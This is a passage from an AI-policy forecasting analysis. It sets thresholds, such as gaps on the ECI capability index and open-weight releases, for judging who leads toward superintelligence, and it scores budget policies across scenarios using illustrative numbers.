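| ECI gap between closed and open-weight models | Under 4 points at six month-ends in a row | Open-weight models, without superintelligence |
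| The same gap | Over 15 points for a year | US labs, with or without superintelligence |
| AI's effect on the pace of research, as measured by outsiders | At least 3x at two US labs | US labs with superintelligence |
| Progress at the frontier | Under 7 ECI points a year for two years, with no agreed slowdown | Open-weight models, without superintelligence |
| Release of weights | None of the three best open-weight developers publishes its top model for a year | US labs, or another holder if a Chinese closed model leads |
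| First place on the ECI | A Chinese closed model holds it for three months | Another holder, with or without superintelligence |
| Government control | A government directs what a leading lab trains | Another holder with superintelligence |
| US–China agreement | A measurable limit on development, with inspections | No superintelligence |

In a Council on Foreign Relations survey that asked about some similar events, more than 60 percent of respondents said that nationalising a frontier lab or a serious accident would concentrate frontier capabilities. The effect of a binding treaty is more ambiguous, since 43 percent thought it would concentrate capabilities, perhaps by limiting who could build frontier models.

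Recent news shows why thresholds help. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists reports from the end of November that Anthropic was delaying training of its next model and introducing a 14-day waiting period for AI self-improvement. OpenAI then supported slower development without giving specifics. Both are evidence that a slowdown has become more likely, but neither is an enforceable limit. At 27 ECI points a year, a single 14-day wait would reduce progress by about one point.

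### Choosing a policy under several scenarios

A government can act without knowing which cell will occur. It can score each policy in every cell, then look for one that does reasonably well under different probabilities. In this example, which uses invented scores out of 10, a government can spend all its budget on extending the US lead, all on preparing for dangerous abilities to spread, or half on each. Preparation could include fixing software flaws and improving defences against engineered diseases.

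| Cell or result | Extend the lead | Prepare for spread | Half on each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US labs, superintelligence | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Open-weight models, superintelligence | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Another holder, superintelligence | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| US labs, no superintelligence | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Open-weight models, no superintelligence | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Another holder, no superintelligence | 3 | 6 | 5 |
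| **Average with a 60% chance of superintelligence** | 5.7 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| **Average with a 30% chance of superintelligence** | 4.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| **Largest shortfall from the best choice in any cell** | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Someone choosing only between the first two policies would first have to settle the dispute about superintelligence. Under either probability, splitting the budget works about as well as the better of the two, and is never more than 2 points below the best choice. Mixed policies do well here because the scoring is based on the assumption that the first half of each budget achieves more than the second. If a policy worked only at full scale, splitting the money could be the worst option.

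The policies Anthropic recommends for keeping a US lead differ in how useful they would be across the scenarios. Tighter chip controls and curbs on distillation are most valuable if US labs are close to superintelligence, and less valuable if open-weight models have already caught up. Faster adoption would bring benefits in more of the scenarios, though in those with superintelligence it could also spread systems that people don't yet know how to control.

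A US ban on powerful open-weight models looks much less dependable. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that another country would eventually train and publish such models, which would enter the US market with less oversight. A ban could work if the other leading countries joined it, so its score depends heavily on whether they do.

Policies also change the probabilities. If chip controls raised US labs' chance of leading in a world with superintelligence from 65 to 75 percent, their overall chance in the first example would rise from 55 to 61 percent. The forecaster should recalculate the averages with the new probabilities for that policy, instead of using the same column of probabilities for every option.

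When two policies score about the same, the one a government can reverse is usually better. A government can relax chip controls or stop funding a programme if the evidence changes, but nobody can recall published weights. Some spending can also be delayed until a set condition is met. For example, a government could plan an expansion of its cyber defences now and release the money automatically if the ECI gap stays under 4 points for six months.
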